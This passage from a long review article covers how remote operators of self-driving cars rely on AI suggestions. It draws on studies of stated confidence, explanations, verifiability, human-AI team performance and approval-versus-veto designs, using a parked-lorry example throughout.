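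The researchers scored each choice by its expected value, using the stated accuracy as the probability that the suggestion was right and the average ratings from the earlier questionnaire as the values. They call the total for a person's choices the "actual achieved gain" and the highest possible total the "optimal perceived gain". At 90 per cent accuracy, rejecting the suggestion "avoid" loses about 8.3 points, while rejecting "not avoid" loses about 1.3.

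With no time limit, the drivers' achieved gain was on average 15.4 per cent below the optimum. They followed more suggestions as the stated accuracy rose, especially between 60 and 90 per cent, but the share they followed stayed below the stated accuracy. By the study's own formula, this is a mistake, because at 90 per cent drivers should follow every suggestion in all three tasks. A driver who follows only nine in ten because nine in ten are right doesn't know which one is wrong, so the one she rejects will usually be right.

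By this standard, the drivers relied somewhat too little on the more accurate systems. They could see the road on the monitor, so they may have had reasons that the formula leaves out. At 60 per cent, the right policy is different and depends on the task. At the junction, for example, a perfect driver would follow only the "avoid" suggestions.

### Half a second to decide

The third study, also with 54 people, set a time limit and fixed the stated accuracy at 90 per cent. An alarm sounded 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds after the voice finished the suggestion. The gap between achieved and optimal gain was 48.8 per cent with 0.5 seconds, 38.4 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 24.4 per cent with 2.5 seconds. Based on the average ratings, the formula gives a gap of about 62 per cent for pressing the keys at random.

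Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to two habits, following the suggestion without thinking and choosing the cautious option whatever the suggestion. One driver described the first habit: "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." But at a stated accuracy of 90 per cent, someone who always followed the suggestion would score exactly the optimum. If the researchers applied their formula as defined, the gap must therefore have come from suggestions that people rejected.

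How much drivers lost by being cautious varied widely between the tasks. A driver who avoided at every junction would lose about 18 per cent of the optimum, while one who never overtook would lose about 85 per cent. The second figure is based on the questionnaire's overtaking ratings, which probably understate the danger, so a hurried driver who stays behind a slow lorry may be making a better choice than her score suggests.

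Zhang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which habit appeared in which task. In their results, people with less time followed more suggestions at the junction and became more cautious about overtaking and routes. But when they explain the design of their next study, they describe nearly the opposite, with drivers avoiding at the junction against the car's advice and following blindly in the other two tasks. The evidence for the growing gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for its explanation.

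The researchers' account of the outcomes is also inconsistent. They say that each pair of trials had one correct and one incorrect outcome. If this means that half the suggestions were wrong, the car was right 50 per cent of the time while the voice claimed 90. But they also say that they set the outcomes as in the second study, where outcomes matched the stated accuracy. Their other results fit poorly with half the suggestions being wrong. Achieved gain correlated strongly with the share of choices that were actually right (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation). If half the suggestions had been wrong, following more of them would not have made people right more often, so a gain calculated from the stated 90 per cent should hardly have correlated with correctness.

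A true accuracy of 90 per cent would have been hard to achieve because each driver met only four trials for each combination of task and time limit, and four trials can be 75 or 100 per cent right but not 90. The drivers also pressed keys instead of steering or braking, and the study scored them by the average values of 315 other people. A driver who cared more about arriving on time than they did would appear irrational when she acted on her own preferences.

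A remote operator usually has more time, so the time limits matter to her mainly because they show what could happen if a company pressed her to answer faster.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve hurried decisions with a warning sound. They recruited eight people on a campus and gave each of them 12 trials with no alert, 12 with three beeps before every suggestion, and 12 with beeps only in the kinds of case where people had chosen poorly in the previous study. Participants achieved 29.0 per cent of the optimal gain without beeps, 40.5 per cent with constant beeps and 79.0 per cent with selective ones. They said that constant beeping made them indifferent to it.

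These figures are too unstable to support a design. Without beeps, the eight people reached only 29 per cent of the optimum, although some of their trials allowed 2.5 seconds, while the 54 people in the third study reached 51 per cent with half a second. Selective beeps produced only 4.3 per cent more correct choices than constant ones, or at most about four choices in 96 trials. A follow-up that added pictures to the sounds had only four participants.

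### Confidence that sends people to look

In the studies with simulated cars, the voice stated the system's overall accuracy, not its confidence in each suggestion. A confidence figure for each suggestion ought to be more useful, because it could show an operator which ones to check more carefully. The clearest success comes from aviation, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). In that study, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator while a decision aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, which changed as conditions did.

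The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports in its review of the experiment that the display also led many of these pilots to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

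Experiments in automated driving found similar benefits for drivers who might have to take over. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues in which seven bars on the dashboard showed how certain the car was. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road at other tasks, yet took over faster when they had to. The bars presumably helped them choose when it was safe to look away.

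Kunze and colleagues tested an uncertainty display with 34 people in a simulated self-driving car. The car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. Half of them saw the display, an animated heart that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and up to 140 times in thick fog. Near the end, the car came within seven seconds of a stopped vehicle and asked the driver to take over.

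Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but only the group with the display trusted the car less as visibility fell. Drivers in that group also looked at the road more and did less of the search task. When they took over, their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They did not start to react significantly sooner, so the advantage seems to have come from knowing what was around them before the car asked them to take over.

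Drivers who used the display reported more effort and spent about 12 per cent of the 80 seconds before the takeover looking at the heart. They completed less of the search task, even in clear air, because they had to keep checking whether the beat had changed. An operator who answers one request at a time would avoid most of this extra work, since the confidence figure need not change while she decides, but someone who supervises several vehicles would not.

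When confidence was low, the pilots' display and the drivers' heart display prompted people to look at something that could help them, such as the aircraft's response or the traffic ahead. Neither display settled a choice on its own. It is less certain whether a confidence figure also helps people accept or reject a particular answer.

### Confidence and the choice to accept

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied how 72 online workers responded to a computer model's answers and stated confidence. Each worker read short profiles from the 1994 American census and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice profiles with feedback, they judged 40 more, giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the model's. Half the workers saw the model's confidence, stated as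 how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that this figure was well calibrated. Half the workers had to decide whether to let the model decide a case without seeing its answer.

Showing people the model's confidence changed their behaviour in the right direction. Those who saw it switched to the model's answer more often when the confidence was above 80 per cent, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60 per cent. Those who did not see it switched at about the same rate throughout. The pattern was the same whether or not people could see the model's answer. However, the final answers of those who saw the confidence were no more accurate.

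The workers' own ability explains this. They were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the model was at least slightly more accurate at every level of confidence. People also found the profiles hard when the model's confidence was low, so they gained nothing by keeping their own answer. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tested a condition in which they removed marital status from the model's data and told people that they had information the model lacked. People switched to the model's answer just as often, perhaps because it was almost as accurate without marital status.

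People had a better chance to check the advice in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, who trained 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission by weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A software aid recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that it was right 90 per cent of the time when highly confident and 60 per cent when somewhat confident. Each student completed 200 missions, had up to 25 seconds for each, and learned the right answer afterwards.

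The confidence labels made no overall difference to how well students judged the advice. Students who saw the labels accepted 89 per cent of the right advice and rejected 72 per cent of the wrong advice. Students who did not see them accepted 88 per cent and rejected 73 per cent. But the labels changed what students did from one mission to the next.

| Aid's stated confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Average time for a right decision |
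|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident (60%) | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| Highly confident (90%) | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

When the aid's stated confidence was lower, students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, but they did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The pilots reacted similarly, but more strongly.

These rates mean that the students made the right choice in about 82 per cent of the low-confidence missions, roughly the same as in training without the aid, and in about 88 per cent of the high-confidence missions. They also had little to gain from following the aid more often when its confidence was high. If they had accepted all the high-confidence advice and changed nothing else, their overall share of right choices would have risen only from about 85 to 86 per cent.

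The experiment counts every mistake equally, however, and at the lorry a wrong approval does far more harm than an unnecessary detour. Among 100 suggestions that are each 60 per cent likely to be right, operators would reject about 2.4 more right ones and 4 more wrong ones if they responded as the students did to low-confidence rather than high-confidence advice. If an unnecessary detour loses 120 and a wrong path loses 880 more than the detour, the extra caution loses about 290 and saves about 3,500. A confidence figure can therefore be worth showing even if it doesn't raise the number of right answers, as long as it leads operators to make less harmful mistakes.

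### Warnings that don't match the road

All these benefits depend on the stated confidence matching the system's real performance. Researchers controlled the conditions in the experiments with pilots' icing, census profiles and uncrewed vehicles, and in the last two they made sure that the confidence was accurate. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (2017) examined what happens when the confidence is inaccurate. Drivers received notices that the car's confidence had fallen, and the car sometimes began to drift out of its lane. When the notices perfectly matched the real need to take over, fewer drivers responded late. When the notices matched it poorly and drivers could not see why the car was drifting, they were least likely to take over before a drift began, and some responded later. The paper calls this a "cry wolf" effect. The drivers still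 rated the notices as useful and acceptable, so a company that only surveyed its operators might not discover the problem.

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts found that 20 drivers in a simulator made more correct takeover decisions when the displayed confidence matched the car's actual reliability.

People may ignore a display even when it is correct. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which participants used a drone to inspect roads for potholes, either checking by eye or relying on the drone's software. They could see and hear when bad weather set in, and a reliability indicator showed a large drop in the software's performance. Those who got no further prompt kept using the software about as much as before, although they would have done better by eye.

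Other groups received a prompt when they seemed to be trusting the software too much. In the bad weather they distinguished potholes from undamaged road better than the group without prompts, and the difference was statistically significant for a prompt in words. The share of right answers also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. The prompts got people to reconsider, which a permanently visible indicator had not done. A remote operator who has approved forty suggestions in a row is in a similar position, and she may not notice that the confidence figure in the corner of her screen has dropped from 98 to 80.

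### Whether two are better than one

A single experiment's result may reflect an unusual task or an unusual group of people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, yielding 370 comparisons between people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

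People with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64. But the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Which of the two was better made a large difference to this second comparison:

| Better performer alone | Pair compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 better |
| The AI system | 0.54 worse |

In one of the experiments, for example, people and an AI system tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The system alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the system 69 per cent. In a second task, identifying birds, the system alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the system 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the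 arrangements they studied, so the result depended largely on how well that person judged when to trust the system.

Neither showing the system's confidence nor showing an explanation significantly changed how well the person and the system did together. The average covers very different tasks and would hide any benefit that appears only when low confidence leads people to something they can check. Comparing the pair with the better of the person or the system alone is also slightly biased against the pair, because the higher of two measured scores is often partly due to luck. That bias is unlikely to explain losses as large as 0.54.

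The original analysis covered experiments published up to June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI, which produces text and images, using software agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, so more capable systems have not removed the problem. The researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong, but the result agrees closely with the earlier one, which came from almost entirely different papers.

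In an April 2026 experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right in 49.8 per cent of cases, which was much better than before but far below what they could have expected from copying it. Each extra point on the scale of confidence in their own first answer cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Keeping the answers they were confident in would have been a good rule if they had known when they were right, but they evidently did not.

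Which results apply to a remote operator depends on whether she handles the requests she receives better than the car's software does. She may be better, because the software sends her cases that are hard for it, and recognising an empty bag is easy for most people. If so, the bird experiment is the better guide, and she can expect to improve on the car's suggestions. If the cases are hard for her too, she is closer to the people who judged hotel reviews. No company has published the figures needed to tell which is true, and the answer could differ between identifying an object and judging the speed of a distant van.

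The two analyses also suggest giving the person and the AI system different parts of a task. In most of the experiments, each answered the whole question, but pairs that divided the task tended to do better. In the 2024 analysis, this result rested on only three experiments and was not statistically significant. It was significant in the 2026 analysis, although the researchers treat it as an idea for further tests. Waymo's question about the cones divides the work in this way, whereas Motional's operator approves a complete plan and so has to judge again what the software has already judged.

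## What explanations add and when they harm

An explanation can help the operator check a suggestion faster by showing her where to look, or it can persuade her that she doesn't need to check at all. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from explanations, but the effects vary widely by type of explanation.

### The questions an explanation can answer

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, sort explanations by the question a person might ask about the car: what it is doing, why, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if circumstances changed. An operator responding to a request on her screen has slightly different questions, and each could change a different answer she gives.

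| Question | Possible explanation at the lorry | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| What has the system detected? | A parked lorry with nobody near it | Approval becomes another action if she can see a man at the tail lift |
| Why this action? | The lorry has not moved for four minutes and the gap is wide enough | An unnecessary detour becomes approval if she can confirm both facts |
| Why not another action? | The side street is closed | She drops the detour, or chooses it if she knows the street has reopened |
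| Why is the system unsure? | The lorry hides the oncoming lane beyond 40 metres | Doing nothing becomes a look at another view, or an order to wait |
| What does the system expect next? | The car will spend 11 seconds in the oncoming lane and meet nobody | Approval becomes an order to wait if she sees a van coming |

Researchers have mostly studied explanations of why a system chose its action. In an overview by Omeiza and colleagues of 20 works on explanations for cars and robots, 19 cover why the vehicle acts as it does. Only two cover why it did not do something else, and both come from Omeiza's own group. The research therefore leaves out much of what an operator needs to compare the path with its alternatives.

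*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) suggests that people in and around an autonomous car care more about what it is doing and why than about predicting what it would do if the scene changed. That may be true of passengers, but an operator about to approve thirty metres of driving in the oncoming lane needs the prediction at least as much as the reason.

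A poor explanation for the lorry request might read: "Obstacle ahead. The suggested path is the safest and most efficient way to continue." The operator can't check "safest" by looking at anything, and the software might well produce the same sentence if a van were approaching, so the message should not change her confidence in the path.

A more useful explanation might read: "Lorry stationary for 4 minutes, driver has left the cab. Gap 3.1 m, car needs 2.5 m. Oncoming lane hidden beyond 40 m. Side street open." The operator can check the lorry against the replay and the side street against the map or a camera, and she can judge roughly whether the gap looks right. The note about the hidden lane is the most valuable, because it shows her what information the car lacks.

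### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the suggestion. Their main example is a maze. If a system only reports that a way out exists, the person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems, whose solutions may take very long to find but little time to check.

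The saving is easy to work out if the check always gives the right verdict. Let T be the time the operator needs to solve the problem herself, C the time she needs to check the explanation, and p the chance that the suggestion is right. She always spends C, and she spends T as well if the check exposes an error, so her expected time is

C + (1 − p) × T

Checking a suggestion saves time on average if the check takes less than p × T, where p is the probability that the suggestion is right and T is the time the operator needs to work out her own path. If p is 60 per cent and T is 30 seconds, checking saves time if it takes less than 18 seconds.

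If a person can check each suggestion perfectly, even a system that is usually wrong can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80 per cent of the time and a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. She accepts the system's right answers and solves the rest herself, so she is right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 per cent, of cases.

Fok and Weld also reviewed published experiments covering 29 tasks. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 others the explanation did not allow verification, and the pair did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three the pair beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could already see the results when they judged which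 explanations were verifiable.

Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which features had influenced the system, for instance by highlighting words in a text. This can expose an obvious mistake, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung, but more often the system makes a bad decision for a believable reason. The system can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the operator to reject a good path. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

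An explanation can also lead people to verify the wrong thing. Suppose someone must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. A route to the recommended exit proves that it is reachable, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict, but did not test, that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. The same logic applies in the lorry example, where a clear path round the obstacle does not show that driving round it is better than taking the detour.

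In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the argument about effort in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to find the one real exit among four in each maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted route to it. Whenever the system was wrong, the route went through a wall.

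In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, showing the route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Solving a maze that small takes so little effort that a drawn route saves almost none. The researchers expected the route to help in mazes of 25 by 25, but found no clear effect there either. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often.

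The format of an explanation mattered as much as its content. When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as those who got no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, so their overreliance was at least partly a choice about how much effort to make.

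A self-driving car's mistakes are rarely as obvious as a path drawn through a wall. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from its picture of the street, so a path that would hit the cyclist looks clear. The operator can find that error only by comparing the path with the camera image.

Checking the explanation at the lorry also helps an operator catch bad suggestions more than confirm good ones. In the maze, an unbroken route proves that the exit is real. In the street, a visible van proves that the path is bad, but an empty stretch of lane does not prove that it is good, because the lorry hides the rest. Catching bad suggestions is still more valuable than confirming good ones, because taking a wrong path is the more serious mistake.

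### Reasons to agree

An explanation that gives people nothing they can check quickly may only make them more likely to agree. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with more than 1,500 people across three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Everyone who had help saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

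On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system alone 84 per cent. People shown the system's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation of the recommendation made no significant difference, with people right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and on the reviews, explanations chosen by a person did no better than the system's own.

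Although the explanation left average accuracy unchanged, people who saw it on the beer reviews and the law school questions did better when the recommendation was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues think this is because most people could see the system's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

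Participants' descriptions of how they used the explanations suggest why the explanations seldom exposed errors. In the sample of responses that the researchers analysed, 138 people described using the explanations. Only 17 of them described checking the system's reasoning, while 29 described using the highlights to read faster. Someone who sees a highlighted sentence near the start of a review may stop reading there and miss criticism at the end.

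Whether extra agreement helps or harms an operator depends on how often the suggestions are right. Suppose she can't wait at the lorry, and explanations make her approve an extra 5 per cent of the right paths and an extra 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If each of 100 suggestions is 60 per cent likely to be right, she approves three more right paths and two more wrong ones. Each right path saves 120 by avoiding a detour and each wrong path loses 880, so the extra approvals save 360 and lose 1,760. If the suggestions are 95 per cent likely to be right, the extra approvals save 570 and lose 220. A persuasive explanation therefore does the most harm when the system's confidence is low, which is also when a designer is most likely to add one.

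### Thinking before the advice appears

A company can also keep the same explanation but change when the operator sees it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches using photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and pick a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Its explanation listed possible replacements with their carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity.

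Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. These steps were meant to make them think. The analysis covers 199 people.

| | No AI system | Suggestion shown at once | Extra step before the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
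| Right ingredient found when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra step cut overreliance, but people who took it still did worse when the system was wrong than people who had no system. It also brought no overall gain. Judging from the averages, the share of people who found the ingredient when the system was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled most of the improvement when it was wrong. The step could still be worthwhile in the lorry case, because it replaces serious mistakes with less serious ones.

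Participants rated the system as more complex when it included an extra step. When the system was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so operators' preferences are again a poor guide to which design works.

The benefit also went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. Their acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77 to 57 per cent, while other people's fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports the view that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such friction, while people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that impose it. Remote operators do high-stakes work, but much of it may feel routine by the end of a shift.

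The three extra steps did not differ significantly in their results, so a company can choose among them on practical grounds. A 30-second delay keeps the street blocked longer on every request. Asking the operator for her own answer first might take only a few seconds, and it would give the company the record it needs to measure how much she relies on the system's suggestions.

### Wrong explanations in a car that drives well

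In the experiments with mazes and reviews, a wrong explanation came with a wrong answer. A car can also act correctly while its display explains the action incorrectly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Did My Car Say?* with 232 people who watched short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. The analysis covered 24 scenes, from parking to avoiding a pedestrian. Each participant watched nine scenes three times, with the same driving but different explanations on the dashboard and over the speakers.

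One version of the explanation stated the right action and the right reason, as in "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another stated the right action but gave a nonexistent cyclist as the reason. The last version stated both incorrectly, with the car announcing that it was merging right while it was slowing down.

| Average result | Both right | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
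|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car and not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People rated the driving lower when the announcements were wrong, even though the driving itself never changed. Wrong announcements that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them lowered confidence in the driving more than harmless ones did. The viewers were mostly young and rated videos without being able to intervene, so the figures do not measure how an operator would respond to a real request. Watching the same scene three times probably also made the errors easier to notice.

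The effect on ratings of the driving surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it may have been sensible. If the label "cyclist" comes from the same software that plans the path, a wrong label is evidence that the software has misread the scene. If a separate program wrote the label afterwards, the error is much weaker evidence about the path. An operator who sees a wrong label on a good path may be right to hesitate, or she may reject the path without good reason, and she can't tell which from the screen alone.

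The information people prefer may also differ from the information that makes them safer. According to Kaufman and colleagues, an earlier study by Koo and colleagues found that people drove more safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but preferred hearing only why.

### Too much detail for drone supervisors

When an operator supervises several machines, each explanation also takes attention away from the other machines. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience recordings of drone searches, each about 90 seconds long. The drones adapted to mist, followed people they had detected, or requested help, and the screen explained what they were doing. In some recordings a drone made an error, such as starting to follow an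 object it had misidentified as a person.

Two recordings each showed one drone reacting to mist that was not there while another correctly detected a person. With brief explanations, 64 per cent of the online workers understood what both drones were doing and why, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. The 78 workers were spread over five recordings, so the gap could easily be chance, but the comments also support brief explanations. The most frequent complaint was that things happened too fast. On average, participants could correctly report about four details, whatever the number of events, and the researchers recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information.

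When a drone mistook an object for a person, five of the seven experts accepted that somebody was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to believe the drones. Their experiment cannot establish this because everybody saw some kind of explanation, so people might have believed the drones just as readily without one.

When a drone has low confidence, they propose that the explanation should direct the user to inspect the video and confirm or refute the drone's report. They expect this to produce more correct decisions than showing a confidence score alone. They did not test this hypothesis, and they acknowledge that such explanations would add to the supervisor's workload.

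The proposal fits the maze results, since it points people to something they can check. But in the study's recording with the false person, 81 per cent of the online workers looked at the video or wanted to, yet on average they got only 23 per cent of the questions about the situation right. Several complained that they could not make out the objects. Sending an operator to a camera helps only if that camera shows the thing in doubt, and at the lorry, a message to "check the front camera" would show her the back of the lorry.

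### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the suggestion, but a fluent, plausible explanation may not do so. Omeiza and colleagues describe a design in which one model predicts the car's acceleration and changes of course from images, while another generates the text that explains them. The text model is trained on driving videos with explanations written by people, so it learns what a person would write about such a scene. It could generate "The lorry is parked with its hazard lights on" when the lights are flashing, whether or not they influenced the first model's prediction.

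Most datasets for this kind of training contain only video of the surroundings and no record of the car's internal state, so Omeiza and colleagues doubt that explanations based on them will be very faithful to the car. Researchers disagree about whether coloured maps showing which parts of an image a network gave most weight to count as explanations. Omeiza and colleagues regard these maps as useful in some cases and ineffective in others.

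Atakishiyev and colleagues asked LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, about five driving scenes. It explained the scenes correctly when the questions were straightforward but failed when they were misleading. A misleading question might be "Why is the car turning to the left?" when the car is turning right. LLaVA was not driving, so it could not report what had caused the car's actions, even when it answered correctly.

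Five scenes is a small sample, and newer models may handle such questions better. Still, an operator who can ask a car questions in words should avoid questions that assume the answer. For example, "What is in the oncoming lane?" is a better question than "Why is it safe to pass?", which invites reasons why it is safe.

Some driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, produce written reasoning as well as a path. The text may not determine the path, which may also depend directly on the camera images. Engineers can test the connection by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the hazard lights from the images, and running the model again. If the path and its score stay the same, the lights probably had little influence, although the empty cab might have been enough to justify the path without them. Engineers can also edit the text, replacing "the lane is clear" with "a van is approaching".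 If the model still pulls out, the operator should not treat its written reasons as evidence about the path.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the operator can check the answer. If a message mentions an open side street and the operator can see it on the camera, that fact is useful even if the planner didn't use it.

But faithfulness matters when she combines the system's confidence with what she sees. If the message lists the man unloading boxes as a reason, she will assume the 60 per cent already accounts for him. If the text model added him afterwards and he played no part in the planner's calculation, she will be discarding evidence that should have raised her estimate to 92 per cent. Over many requests, unfaithful reasons would also mislead her about when the system fails.

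### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, a researcher on explanations in AI, has proposed leaving out the recommendation. In his approach, known as evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against several options and the person chooses. For the lorry, the screen might show this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Drive round | Lorry stationary for 4 minutes, gap wide enough | Oncoming lane hidden beyond 40 m |
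| Wait | Driver is in view and may move the lorry | Two vehicles are blocking the street |
| Detour | Side street open | Longer journey |

Fok and Weld think such a display could stop people from fixating on the first answer they see, but would take more mental effort.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested an explanation that changed with the system's confidence. In one task, the system judged whether reviews were positive or negative. When its confidence was above about 89 per cent, people saw only the evidence for the recommended answer. Below that threshold, they also saw the best evidence for the alternative, such as the most negative sentence in a review that the system had called positive. With this counter-evidence, people agreed less often with low-confidence recommendations, as the researchers had hoped, but their final answers were no more accurate.

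Doubting the system was evidently not enough, because people still had to find the right answer themselves. The result also doesn't settle the case for Miller's proposal, since the recommendation stayed on the screen throughout. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists gave some reason to hide the recommendation in doubtful cases, but when the radiologists didn't see the prediction, they didn't get a list of evidence from the system either.

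A display that gives evidence without a recommendation still influences the operator. If it lists five points for driving round and one against, it has in effect recommended driving round. It also takes longer to read, and Bansal, Wu and colleagues warn that giving only evidence may lose the time that advice saves. This kind of display seems best suited to requests where the car is stationary, the system's confidence is low and the alternatives are about equally good. It would waste the operator's time when the system's confidence is very high and she can confirm the path at a glance.

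The system could choose which evidence to show based on what the operator already knows. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) has adapted SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, to highlight information that adds to what the person already has. In the lorry example, such a method might leave out the hazard lights, which the operator can see, and show her that the car's microphones have picked up an engine beyond the lorry.

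## What happens when the operator does nothing

When an operator gives no answer, the vehicle still has to do something. At the parked lorry, "doing nothing" could mean three things. The operator may study the street and order the car to stay where it is. She may leave the request unanswered. Or, if the car is designed to act unless somebody objects, she may read the suggested path, agree with it and deliberately let the car proceed.

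| What the operator does | Car that needs approval | Car that acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it to stay | Stays | Stays |
| Never sees the request | Stays | Drives round the lorry |
| Agrees and stays silent | Stays | Drives round the lorry |

Only the order to stay has the same effect on both cars. An operator who changes employer, or who handles two kinds of vehicle in one shift, needs to know what each vehicle does when she gives no input. The cases in the last two rows also look the same in a log of her inputs, so nobody reading it later can tell whether she looked at the street.

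### Approval and veto

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, put the two designs next to each other on a ten-level scale of automation that ends with the computer acting entirely alone. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. If the person does nothing, the computer therefore carries out the action at level 6 but not at level 5.

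Motional's operators approve plans, as at level 5. What other companies' vehicles do when nobody answers depends on the situation. Interiano told Senator Markey that an Aurora truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no answer. A Waymo car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits for the answer, but one that detects a collision pulls over whether or not an agent confirms it. It usually settles other questions itself before an agent replies, so an agent who wants a car to stay where it is can't rely on not answering.

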